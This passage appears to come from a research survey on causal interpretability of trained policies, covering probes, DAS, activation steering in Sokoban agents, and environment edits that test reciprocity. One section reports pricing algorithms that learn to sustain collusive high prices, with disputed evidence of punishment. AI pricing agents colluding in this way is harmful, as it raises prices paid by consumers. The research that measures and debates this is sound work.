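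To find such directions in larger networks, DAS rotates the hidden state, replaces one or more rotated coordinates with the source's values, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the method also reserves some coordinates for activity that has no effect on behaviour. The experimenter must supply a rule that gives the right output for every pair of base and source, such as "contribute if the partner's average is above one half". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the patched network's output agrees with the rule.

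This score also needs a baseline. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers usually estimate the score from randomly sampled inputs because they cannot test every combination. If half of the partners are generous and half are stingy, two randomly chosen games have the same type of partner half of the time. The rule predicts no change for those pairs, so an edit that does nothing can score 50%.

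Even a perfect score may not establish what the direction encodes. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. They found a subspace with 100% accuracy for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the subspace represented the two words separately, not the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that seems to hold a partner's average contribution might instead hold the partner's last few moves, which later layers use to compute a response. An experimenter could check this by swapping one remembered move at a time.

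### Redirecting an agent in Sokoban

The most detailed experiments of this kind on policies trained by reinforcement learning use Sokoban, a single-player puzzle. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each action. The agent has no separate model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

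For each square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes predicted both variables much better from the network than from the board. The predictions for all squares usually form connected paths, which the researchers interpret as the agent's plan.

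To change the plan, they added a probe's weight vector $w_k$ for the desired answer $k$ to the 32 numbers $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers designed two kinds of level. In one, the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each kind had 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs. As a control, the researchers used random vectors of similar length.

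| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| **2** | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| **3** | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. Results varied widely among the five sets, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's path in layer 3, so at least one set must have redirected the agent in well over half of the levels. This can happen because the levels offer only two routes, and almost anything that puts the agent off the short route may send it along the long one. The probe vectors clearly did better, but five sets of random vectors are too few to measure how often arbitrary edits succeed.

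Other results are harder to explain as disturbance. After an edit, the probes showed a new connected route that included squares the researchers had not edited, so the network had apparently built a plan around the change. The researchers also made 200 levels that the agent never solved without intervention, because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed. Adding probe vectors that represented a better first move allowed it to solve levels of this kind. An edit that only damages the network can easily lengthen the agent's path, but it is unlikely to help the agent solve puzzles.

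The effect also depended on the layer. In the corridor levels, editing the agent's intended step worked well in layer 2, while editing the intended push worked no better there than random vectors. In layer 3, editing the push worked much better than editing the step. Probes could decode both variables from every layer, so probing would not have revealed this difference.

Bush and colleagues also multiplied the vectors by a range of factors and found that edits failed more often when they were very weak or very strong. Editing more squares along the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones, presumably because large edits push the activations outside their normal range. Edits also succeeded less often when the researchers stopped adding the "never" vector to the short route, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Much of the control over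 the agent's path therefore seems to come from blocking the short route.

### Probe accuracy and causal effect

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a network of the same design on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. They probed for four variables and steered the network with the smallest edit that raised a probe's output to a target, also setting the outputs for the other directions to zero. They then measured each variable's average causal effect, the share of cases in which the edit changed the agent's action as intended.

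The probe score in the table is F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The last column is the calculated probability that at least one of three edits would work if each succeeded independently at the average rate.

| Variable | Probe F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case effect | Expected from three independent tries |
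|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of a box** | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| **Direction of the agent** | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| **Next box to move** | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| **Next target to fill** | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Probes decoded the next box slightly more accurately than the agent's direction and not much less accurately than the direction of a box, but editing its representation rarely changed the agent's actions. Probe accuracy therefore did not reliably predict the size of the causal effect. The figures for the three weaker variables may be too high, because the researchers chose the edit strength that worked best for each variable. The table of results also has no random-direction control, so some of the changed actions could reflect general disturbance.

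The researchers noticed that edits to a box's direction tended to fail when the move would leave the box stuck, for example against a wall it had to leave again. The best-case figure allows for the possibility that the agent may not follow edits that would cause such a deadlock. To calculate it, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a deadlock. This raised the success rate from 49.3% to 82.5%, which is slightly below what three independent tries at the original rate would give. The increase is therefore not evidence that deadlocks explain the failures. Testing that explanation would require comparing the success rates of edits that lead to deadlock with those of edits that don't.

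Editing the agent's direction had an average effect of only 7.1% here, whereas Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in more than 90% of their levels. In their handmade levels, both paths led to the boxes and the long one only added some steps, while a wrong step in a hard level may conflict with everything else the agent needs to do. Bush and colleagues also suppressed the entire short path. Taufeeque and colleagues could also reliably choose the agent's path by editing its direction in a simple level with two equally good paths. They suggest that the network gives priority to where the boxes should go and uses the agent's direction as a secondary guide. The causal effect of a variable therefore depends on the situations in which it is measured.

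A small effect is also weak evidence that the network ignores a variable. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the activations for the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied, so the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it instead. A policy in a social dilemma could similarly restore its partner's record from other parts of the hidden state.

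### A partner's corridor

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) adapted the Sokoban method to a pair of agents in a small exploratory experiment. The agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and walk to separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Each is told only its own goal, and both lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Probes were used to predict the partner's corridor from one agent's recurrent state. Their F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about chance, and 0.903 by step five.

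Cao then scaled the probe's vector for a corridor to match the size of the agent's state and added it to that state during a live episode. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. With three corridors tested, one result of this size could easily be chance. The measure also captures only how much the action probabilities changed, not whether the agent became more likely to avoid the right-hand corridor.

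The policy may not use the information. Each agent already knows its own goal, so its partner's corridor may rarely affect where it should go. By step five the partner may also be in or near a corridor, so a probe could predict the partner's destination from its position. The experiment has no raw-input baseline to check this. If the agent avoids collisions by watching the partner's position, it doesn't need to predict the partner's destination.

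Cao considers it more likely that the probe found the wrong direction. The agent's state passes through nonlinear gates and a layer with 2,016 inputs before the network chooses an action, and both may depend on a different combination of activations from the one that best predicts the corridor. The network might also spread the information thinly over many directions. DAS could help determine whether the probe missed the relevant directions or the network doesn't use the information, because it looks for directions that change the action rather than ones that predict the corridor.

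The edit may also have been too weak or too brief. Cao reports a single strength and apparently edited only one step at a time, whereas the Sokoban researchers tried many strengths and repeated their edits. The agent could still see its partner, so the next observation may have corrected the inserted information. Repeating the edit at every step and at several strengths would test both explanations.

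Finally, the two agents shared network parameters. As with the football players, a probe may have predicted the partner's corridor from information about what the agent would do in the partner's place. In that case, the high F1 score would not show that the agent had inferred anything from watching its partner, and the edit might have changed something other than a record of the partner. Cao concludes that future versions should train the agents with separate parameters.

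The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so it cannot show that the policy ignored its partner's corridor. In a second attempt, Cao injected the direction for "dish" into a trained Overcooked agent, and the team's score dropped by 20 points. This effect is larger but no easier to interpret, because the agent may have acted as if it needed a dish, or the edit may just have made it play worse.

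### Why a probe can find the wrong direction

Fitting a probe rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the network uses the activations that make it possible. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can lead ordinary linear regression to a direction that has almost no effect on the output. They analyse the activations along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. A regression probe then gives each component the weight

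$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $z$ is the activation along the component, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $f$ is the variable to predict and $n$ is the number of examples. Ordinary regression has $\lambda = 0$. *Ridge regression* uses a positive $\lambda$, which penalises large weights.

When $\lambda = 0$, the formula divides by the variance, so a component that hardly varies can get a large weight even if it has little to do with the variable. For example, a policy might read its partner's average from a component with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with the average, and ignore another component with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.9 and 10. The probe's direction is therefore 85 degrees from the one the policy reads, and an interchange along it transfers less than 1% of the difference between source and base to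 the component the policy reads. Steering has the same problem, because a small push along the ignored component is enough to bring the probe's output to its target.

With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.89 and 0.10. The angle shrinks to 6 degrees, and an interchange transfers 99% of the difference. The probe is slightly less accurate because it loses most of the information in the quiet component, but its direction is much better for editing.

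Emneby and colleagues compared ordinary probes, ridge probes and DAS in two language tasks. In the first, a small transformer predicted the symbols produced by a process with three hidden states, and the probes recovered the probability of each state. In the second, they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. They then replaced one person's coordinate along the probe with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's. In the table, an angle of 0° would mean the same direction as DAS (or the same plane, for the small transformer).

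| | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small transformer: ordinary probe** | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| **Small transformer: ridge probe** | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| **Small transformer: DAS** | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | – |
| **Llama: ordinary probe** | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| **Llama: ridge probe** | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| **Llama: DAS** | 0.689 | 6.4 | – |

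The ordinary probes predicted best, but edits along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the error stayed at 13.7. The ridge probes were nearly as effective as DAS, even though the researchers fitted them only to predict the variable and used intervention results only to choose $\lambda$. Even DAS gave incomplete control in Llama, where it only roughly halved the error.

Testing a probe on new data does not always reveal that edits along its direction have no effect. The ordinary probe for birth year did worse than the ridge probe on held-out people. In the small transformer, however, the ordinary probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet edits along its direction had no effect. A component that varies little can be reliably correlated with a variable without influencing the output. In a recurrent policy, weak traces of a partner's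 earlier moves could easily produce such components.

The formula applies to regression probes for numerical variables, such as a partner's average contribution. The probes for the partner's corridor were classifiers, and the researchers leave a matching theory for these to future work. Their experiments do not guarantee that a ridge probe will find the direction a network uses, but they show that edits along a very accurate probe's direction can fail even when edits along another direction work. A failed edit along a probe direction is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the variable, including for the two policies where Allchin's edits did no better than random ones.

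A failure is more convincing if a direct search for an effective direction also fails. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the 100 components with the largest weights in Llama's ordinary probe and found no combination that changed the predicted decade. For a game-playing policy, the experimenter could first confirm that the same search finds a direction for something the policy clearly uses, such as the resource level, and then run the search for the partner's record.

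### Edits that work through an idle pathway

An edit can also produce exactly the predicted behaviour when the network does not normally use the edited direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3$$

The number $x$ reaches the output through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is 0 for every input, although changing it would affect the output. If the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 5$, replacing the base's coordinate along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the source's changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, just as if the edit had replaced the number. But $h_3$ still holds 1, and the output changed because the edit used the variation in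 the disconnected unit $h_1$ to activate the dormant unit $h_2$.

The same thing could make an indifferent policy look like a reciprocator. For example, the two-unit policy could have a third unit $d$ that is 0 in every game, and contribute with probability $\sigma(8v + 8d - 4)$, where $v$ is the resource level. At $v = 0.5$, this policy contributes half of the time with any partner. In a game with $u = 0.1$, replacing the coordinate along the direction halfway between the $u$ and $d$ axes with its value from a game against a generous partner ($u = 0.9$) raises $d$ to 0.4 and the contribution probability to 96%. The opposite replacement lowers the probability to 4%. Both effects have the sign and size expected of a reciprocator, but in real games this policy never responds to its partner. Replacing the full values of both $u$ and $d$ would reveal this, because $d$ would stay at 0 and the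 contribution probability would not change.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people and in which one then gives something to the other, so the correct answer was the recipient's name. The researchers used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

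| Patched activations | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| **One internal layer, all of it** | −8% | 0.0% |
| **DAS direction in that layer** | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| **Same direction without its disconnected part** | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| **DAS direction in the shared vector** | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| **Same direction without its disconnected part** | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the internal layer, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole layer had almost none. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the layer's output weights map to zero. The direction in the vector shared by all components passed this check, and other experiments supported its role in the model's normal computation. DAS can therefore find directions that a model normally uses, but patching a direction can also change the output by activating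 a pathway that is normally inactive, and the change in output alone does not show which kind of direction DAS has found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because they think such effects reflect how networks distribute information over many units. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The edit flips only 4.2% of answers, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure, whereas they often see interchange accuracies around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half of the preference, even if this rarely flips the answer on its own.

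Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for disconnected parts would reject clearly genuine directions. In the copying network, patching $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, but they calculate an output of only 1.8 after removing the disconnected part of that direction. Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1. The interchange formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives the full 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The example is too small to show whether the check works in larger networks.

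The disagreement is partly about what an intervention should explain. Wu and colleagues want to discover any causal structure in a network, including structure that cancels out in normal operation. But whether a policy reciprocates depends on how it responds when a real partner becomes more or less generous, so an effect that appears only under an artificial edit is a false positive for that question. Ruling it out requires a mediation test, which checks whether the partner's actual behaviour influences the action through the edited direction.

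### When the search is too flexible

DAS normally uses a rotation, which assumes that the network encodes variables along straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without such a restriction, the method can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that for every output, each layer has some hidden state that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons to represent the algorithm's steps. An unrestricted map can then effectively identify the input from its hidden state, compute what the algorithm would do, and output a new hidden state that gives the right answer.

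This proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, however, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on held-out inputs for a small network with random weights. They reached 100% in the name-completion task on randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained language model.

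A perfect score from a flexible map is thus no evidence that a policy computes its partner's average. Linear maps are safer, though they will miss a variable that the policy encodes nonlinearly. Even a linear search fits many parameters to produce the desired actions, so experimenters should test the result on new partners and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the policy. If the untrained copy scores as well, the search probably created the effect.

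### Controls for editing a partner's record

The experiments on Sokoban and language models suggest several controls for a policy in the public-goods game:

- Edit random directions as well, chosen, as for ablation, so that they change the hidden state by a similar amount. The large variation among random vectors in Sokoban is a reason to use dozens of them instead of five.
- Set the encoded average to several values that occur in real games. A reciprocator's contributions should rise steadily, as in the table at the start of this section. The effect may break down at extreme values, where the activations are no longer normal.
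- Edit in both directions. Raising the average with a stingy partner should increase contributions, and lowering it with a generous partner should reduce them. General damage might make a policy contribute less, but it would be unlikely to produce both effects.
- Compare the chosen direction with the whole layer, using games that differ only in the partner's record. If exchanging one direction changes the action and exchanging everything does not, the edit has probably activated an idle pathway.
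- Use validation probes to check that the encoded resource level and round number stay the same.
- As with ablation, repeat the edit at every step and let the game continue, since the policy may otherwise rebuild its old record from new observations.

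## Changing the partner or the world

An *environment edit* changes the partner, the history of the game or the shared world without changing the network. Unlike an edit to the activations, it cannot fail by targeting the wrong direction. If a policy treats a partner differently when only the history differs, it must have used some information about that history, wherever the network stores it.

### The effect of a partner's record

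Let $s$ be the present physical state of the game, such as the resource level, the players' positions and the round number. The effect of the partner's record on cooperation is

$$\Delta(s) = P(\text{cooperate} \mid do(\text{partner history kind}), s) - P(\text{cooperate} \mid do(\text{partner history hostile}), s)$$

Both histories end in the same state $s$. The effect is positive for a reciprocator, negative for an exploiter and zero for a policy that ignores its partner's record.

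Ordinary play shows only how the policy's cooperation differs between partners who happened to be kind and partners who happened to be hostile. This difference can be misleading, as the table shows by comparing the two-unit policy, which responds only to the resource level, with the reciprocator from the previous sections. Each cell gives the policy's contribution rate with generous partners (average 0.9) and then with stingy ones (average 0.1).

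| | Two-unit policy | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary play** | 75% / 25% | 96% / 4% |
| **Partner assigned at random** | 50% / 50% | 96% / 4% |
| **Partner assigned at random, and its gifts enrich the world** | 92% / 8% | 96% / 4% |
| **The same, with resources reset to 0.8 before the test** | 92% / 92% | 96% / 4% |

Assigning partners at random removes the earlier example's link between generous partners and rich games. But in many games a partner's behaviour changes the world. If a generous partner leaves the resource level at 0.8 and a stingy one leaves it at 0.2, the two-unit policy again looks like a reciprocator, even though the experimenter controlled the partner completely. Only the reset shows that the partner's record has no effect of its own. A recurrent policy might still remember that resources were low a few rounds ago, so a stricter test keeps the resource level the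 same throughout both histories.

The effect can also vary with $s$. Suppose a policy contributes with probability $\sigma(8u + 8v - 8)$, where $u$ is the partner's average and $v$ the resource level. At $v = 0.5$, it contributes 96% of the time with generous partners and 4% with stingy ones. At $v = 1$, it contributes almost always with generous partners and 69% of the time with stingy ones. An experimenter who tested only resource-rich games would greatly underestimate how much the policy reciprocates.

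Experimenters need some pairs of histories that end with the same move by the partner and some that end with different moves. Even tit-for-tat shows no effect if the last moves match, because it only copies that move. If they differ, a policy with no memory can show an effect because it sees the latest move.

### Ways to edit what a policy meets

The simplest edit is a *scripted partner*, whose actions the experimenter fixes in advance. Matiisen and colleagues used fixed-landmark partners of this kind, and Mon-Williams and colleagues also switched partners during an episode. But scripting the partner controls only one side of the game. After ten rounds with a defector, an agent has probably defected too, so its own past moves also differ from those it would have made with a cooperator.

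In a *replayed history*, the experimenter fixes the moves of both the agent and the partner by feeding the network a prepared sequence of observations, then reads the action probabilities at the end. Two sequences can contain the same resources and the same moves by the agent, and differ only in what the partner did. The drawback is that the agent may observe itself making moves it would never have chosen.

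In a *forced deviation*, two trained agents settle into their usual play. The experimenter then overrides one agent's action for a single round and lets both continue. This shows how the other agent responds to a small departure from a familiar history.

When there are several partners, the experimenter can also swap their identities. Suppose an agent recognises its partners by colour, and the red one has been kind and the blue one hostile. If the experimenter swaps their colours just before the test, a policy that tracks individuals should cooperate with the hostile partner. A policy that responds to the general level of cooperation should treat both as before.

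Finally, the experimenter can remove an agent. This can show that a policy depends on the agent's presence, but removal alone provides little evidence about reciprocity because it doesn't test whether the policy responds differently to past kindness and hostility.

### Always defect, always cooperate

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used scripted partners to test whether agents had learned to reciprocate. In each training episode, the agents received random shares of each other's rewards. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of these shares, with a noise level drawn separately for each agent. Agents therefore had a reason to watch what others did, since they couldn't be sure who was a friend or a foe. For the tests, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise, leaving an ordinary ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

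Agents trained without the random preferences always defected. Agents trained with them learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, but they might have cooperated with any partner. To check, Baker paired them with one partner that always defected and another that always cooperated. Agents trained with uncertain preferences defected more against the defector. When agents instead shared rewards equally and knew it, reciprocity never emerged.

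This is good causal evidence because the game has no resources or positions that a partner could change, so the partner's moves must have caused the difference. It does not show how much of the record the agents used, because they observed both players' last moves and could have reacted to those alone. Baker's criterion in one comparison was also lenient. It counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector, while tit-for-tat would defect nine more times.

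The test can also miss policies that respond to their partner. In Baker's version of the game, each agent gets 2 per round for mutual cooperation, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4. An agent could learn to cooperate with partners who retaliate and exploit those who don't. It would defect against both scripted partners and score about zero on the test, even though its choices depend on how its partner behaves. Adding a tit-for-tat partner would reveal this.

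Baker's test of indirect reciprocity comes closer to the definition of $\Delta(s)$. Two of three agents played at a time while the third watched. In the test, the agent under study only watched until the last round, when it first played a scripted defector or cooperator. Its own past moves and earnings were therefore the same in both cases. Agents trained with uncertain preferences usually matched the behaviour they had seen, while agents trained selfishly or without uncertainty did not.

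The watching agent might still have responded to the general level of defection, since the third player probably defected more when facing a defector. Baker's other test addresses this by having an agent play a few rounds with another trained agent, watch that agent play a defector, and then play both. The first agent tended to cooperate more with the trained agent than with the defector, by up to 60% in some training runs, but the distinction was far from perfect. The distinction also appeared only in agents that had often met earlier versions of their partners during training.

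### Influence measured by prediction

Scripting a partner is easy when its only choices are to cooperate or defect. In more complex environments, researchers have sometimes measured influence from recorded play instead. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent, the "innovator", with four "imitators". The imitators earned extra reward for matching how much the innovator helped others, so the researchers built in the motive to reciprocate. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Groups with imitators cleared more waste and collected more apples than groups of selfish agents.

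To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, the researchers trained a separate network to predict every agent's next action from recordings. This network passes information between agents along directed links, and they used the size of the activations on a link as a measure of influence.

| Training group | Innovator to imitator | Imitator to innovator | Imitator to imitator | Selfish to selfish |
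|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitators with a hand-coded measure of helping** | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | – |
| **Imitators with a learned measure of helping** | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| **Selfish agents only** | – | – | – | 0.27 |

Eccles and colleagues call this influence in the sense of Granger causality, meaning that one agent's past helps predict another's future. It is a correlation, not the result of an intervention. If the innovator and the imitators both head for the river when waste builds up, and the innovator reacts sooner, its movements will predict theirs even if they ignore it. The prediction network also received the positions of waste and apples, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. The gap between 0.97 and 0.30 is suggestive, but 0.35 is not much larger than the 0.27 among selfish agents.

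In a real intervention, several copies of a trained innovator continued learning in Cleanup without imitators. Contributions and rewards soon fell. This shows that the innovator's cooperation depended on imitators being present, probably because they had reduced the reward for selfishness. But the experiment tests what the innovators learned after the change, not how a fully trained policy responds to a partner's record.

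A direct test would be to freeze the imitators' policies and script the innovator either to clean or to stay in the orchard. The experimenter would have to keep the amount of waste equal in both conditions, since an innovator that cleans leaves less work for everyone else. If the imitators still cleaned more after watching the innovator clean, the innovator's behaviour would have caused the difference.

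### One forced price cut

Economists have studied forced deviations the most, in research on whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices by *Q-learning*. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimated future profits for every price it could charge in every situation, and it learns to choose the price with the highest estimate. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so 15 possible prices give 225 situations.

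At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist would charge about 1.92. The algorithms settled on prices between these two and earned 85% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. High prices can result from poor learning as well as collusion, so the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one round and then let both algorithms continue.

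The other firm also lowered its price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first lost more in later profits than it initially gained. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment. After small forced cuts, both firms then charged even less than the forced price, which the researchers consider hard to explain as a system drifting back to its resting point. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also earned little more than competitive profits.

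Demand never changes in this simulation and the algorithms observe only the previous prices, so the forced cut clearly caused the rival's response. The dispute is about whether that response is a punishment that keeps prices high.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, studied a simpler version with two prices and showed that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same pattern after a forced cut. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that algorithms can even learn to punish themselves, with reward and punishment that do not depend on the rival's actions at all. A fall in both prices is thus not enough, and researchers have to look at the response of the firm that did not deviate, as Calvano and colleagues did. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars follow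 price increases as well as cuts.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, brought many of these tests together. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, froze them and reproduced the original pattern. When they forced one firm to cut its price, the rival's price fell from about 1.78 to 1.47 on average. When they instead forced the firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival, the rival's price still fell, to about 1.51. The two responses differed by about one step on the price scale. An experimenter who compared only the forced cut with undisturbed play would see a large effect and could easily mistake it for reciprocity.

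They also traced what each pair would do from all 225 situations. In 89% of pairs, every situation eventually led back to the same prices, so a return after a forced cut was inevitable. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92%, as a sign that the algorithms reliably restart cooperation. The return is expected under either interpretation, so it doesn't show which is right. Pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, but took almost three times as long as trained pairs, which returned in 99%.

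Whether a price cut is profitable is a better test of whether the response deters a rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-round cut did not pay in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen algorithm, including plans that deviate for many rounds. This strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the algorithm's own. The response therefore usually makes a brief price cut unprofitable, but a well-planned one can still pay. On this account, prices stay high because the algorithms stop exploring before they discover better strategies.

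This result is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which both algorithms played a best response along their usual path in about half of all sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of their 1,024 pairs. They suggest that the earlier check covered only one-step improvements, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which should include longer plans. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. Pairs trained by a rule closer to the original left a possible gain of 10.4%, but there were only five of them, too few to show whether training matters here.

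Other recent work still finds punishment. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used actor-critic neural networks instead of tables. In 36% of cases, the rival's learned response made a one-round deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider one-round deviations too weak a test, though their own results cover only Q-learning tables. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports a pattern of punishment and return under some price-updating rules but not others. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also treats learned prices as backed by threats, but its evidence for this comes from Calvano and colleagues.

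Whether such a response counts as punishment depends partly on the definition, since a strategy can sustain high prices by punishing every departure from them, including increases. Reciprocity also requires responding differently to a rival that helps and one that harms, which the replicated Q-learning pairs hardly do.

### Coordination without a history

Agents can also do well together without using each other's past behaviour. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. The agents share a reward for accurate predictions, and each sees the previous actions of two neighbours. The task seems to require agents to model one another. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations.

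| | Four agents trained together | Two replaced by scripted agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurrent** | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| **No memory** | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| **Recurrent, blind** | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| **No memory, blind** | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well because the group had settled into fixed habits during training, which made every agent predictable. The swap in the second column shows that the other agents also relied on these habits. The recurrent agents could see some of what the scripted agents did and could have adapted, but they scored barely higher than the blind ones.

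Tessera and colleagues also found that the agents' actions shared little information with their observations or hidden states. This is weaker evidence, because the actions of an agent that always repeats one action share no information with its observations, even if the agent would react to an unusual partner. Replacing the partner directly tests whether it would react.

The same kinds of network could use history when the task required it. New agents were trained with two scripted partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point, so the agents could not predict them from a fixed habit. Recurrent agents learned to follow the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. For social dilemmas, this suggests training a blind version of the policy as a routine check. If the blind version cooperates just as successfully, then successful cooperation in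 that game is not evidence of reciprocity.

The pricing algorithms also depended on the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen algorithms from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. A policy that had learned a general rule for rewarding and punishing partners should have kept prices higher with a new one.

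### Removing other vehicles

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined edits to the environment with edits inside the network. They trained driving policies by reinforcement learning and by imitation of human drivers, then randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. With no other vehicles present, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier with fewer vehicles to avoid. Performance fell less for policies trained on more data.

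The policies clearly depended on the presence of other vehicles, but not only as obstacles to avoid. They may have used the vehicles as clues to where the road goes. Removing an agent also has the same weakness as zero ablation. An empty road was unusual in the training data, so the policies may have driven badly just because the scene was unfamiliar.

Jeon and colleagues adapted the Sokoban method of Bush and colleagues to examine how the policies used information about other vehicles. They fitted one probe to predict where another vehicle would go and a second to predict where the policy's own vehicle would go. Then they added the first probe's direction for a chosen position to the early-layer activations for the other vehicle, and used the second probe to read the policy's plan from a later layer.

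For the policy trained by reinforcement learning, the decoded plan changed in 37 of 58 cases. In 53 of the 58, the researchers had inserted a false prediction that put the other vehicle in the policy's path. They corrected a mistaken prediction in only 5, so this policy provides little evidence about the benefits of correction. In several examples, the new plan avoided a collision or returned to the right route.

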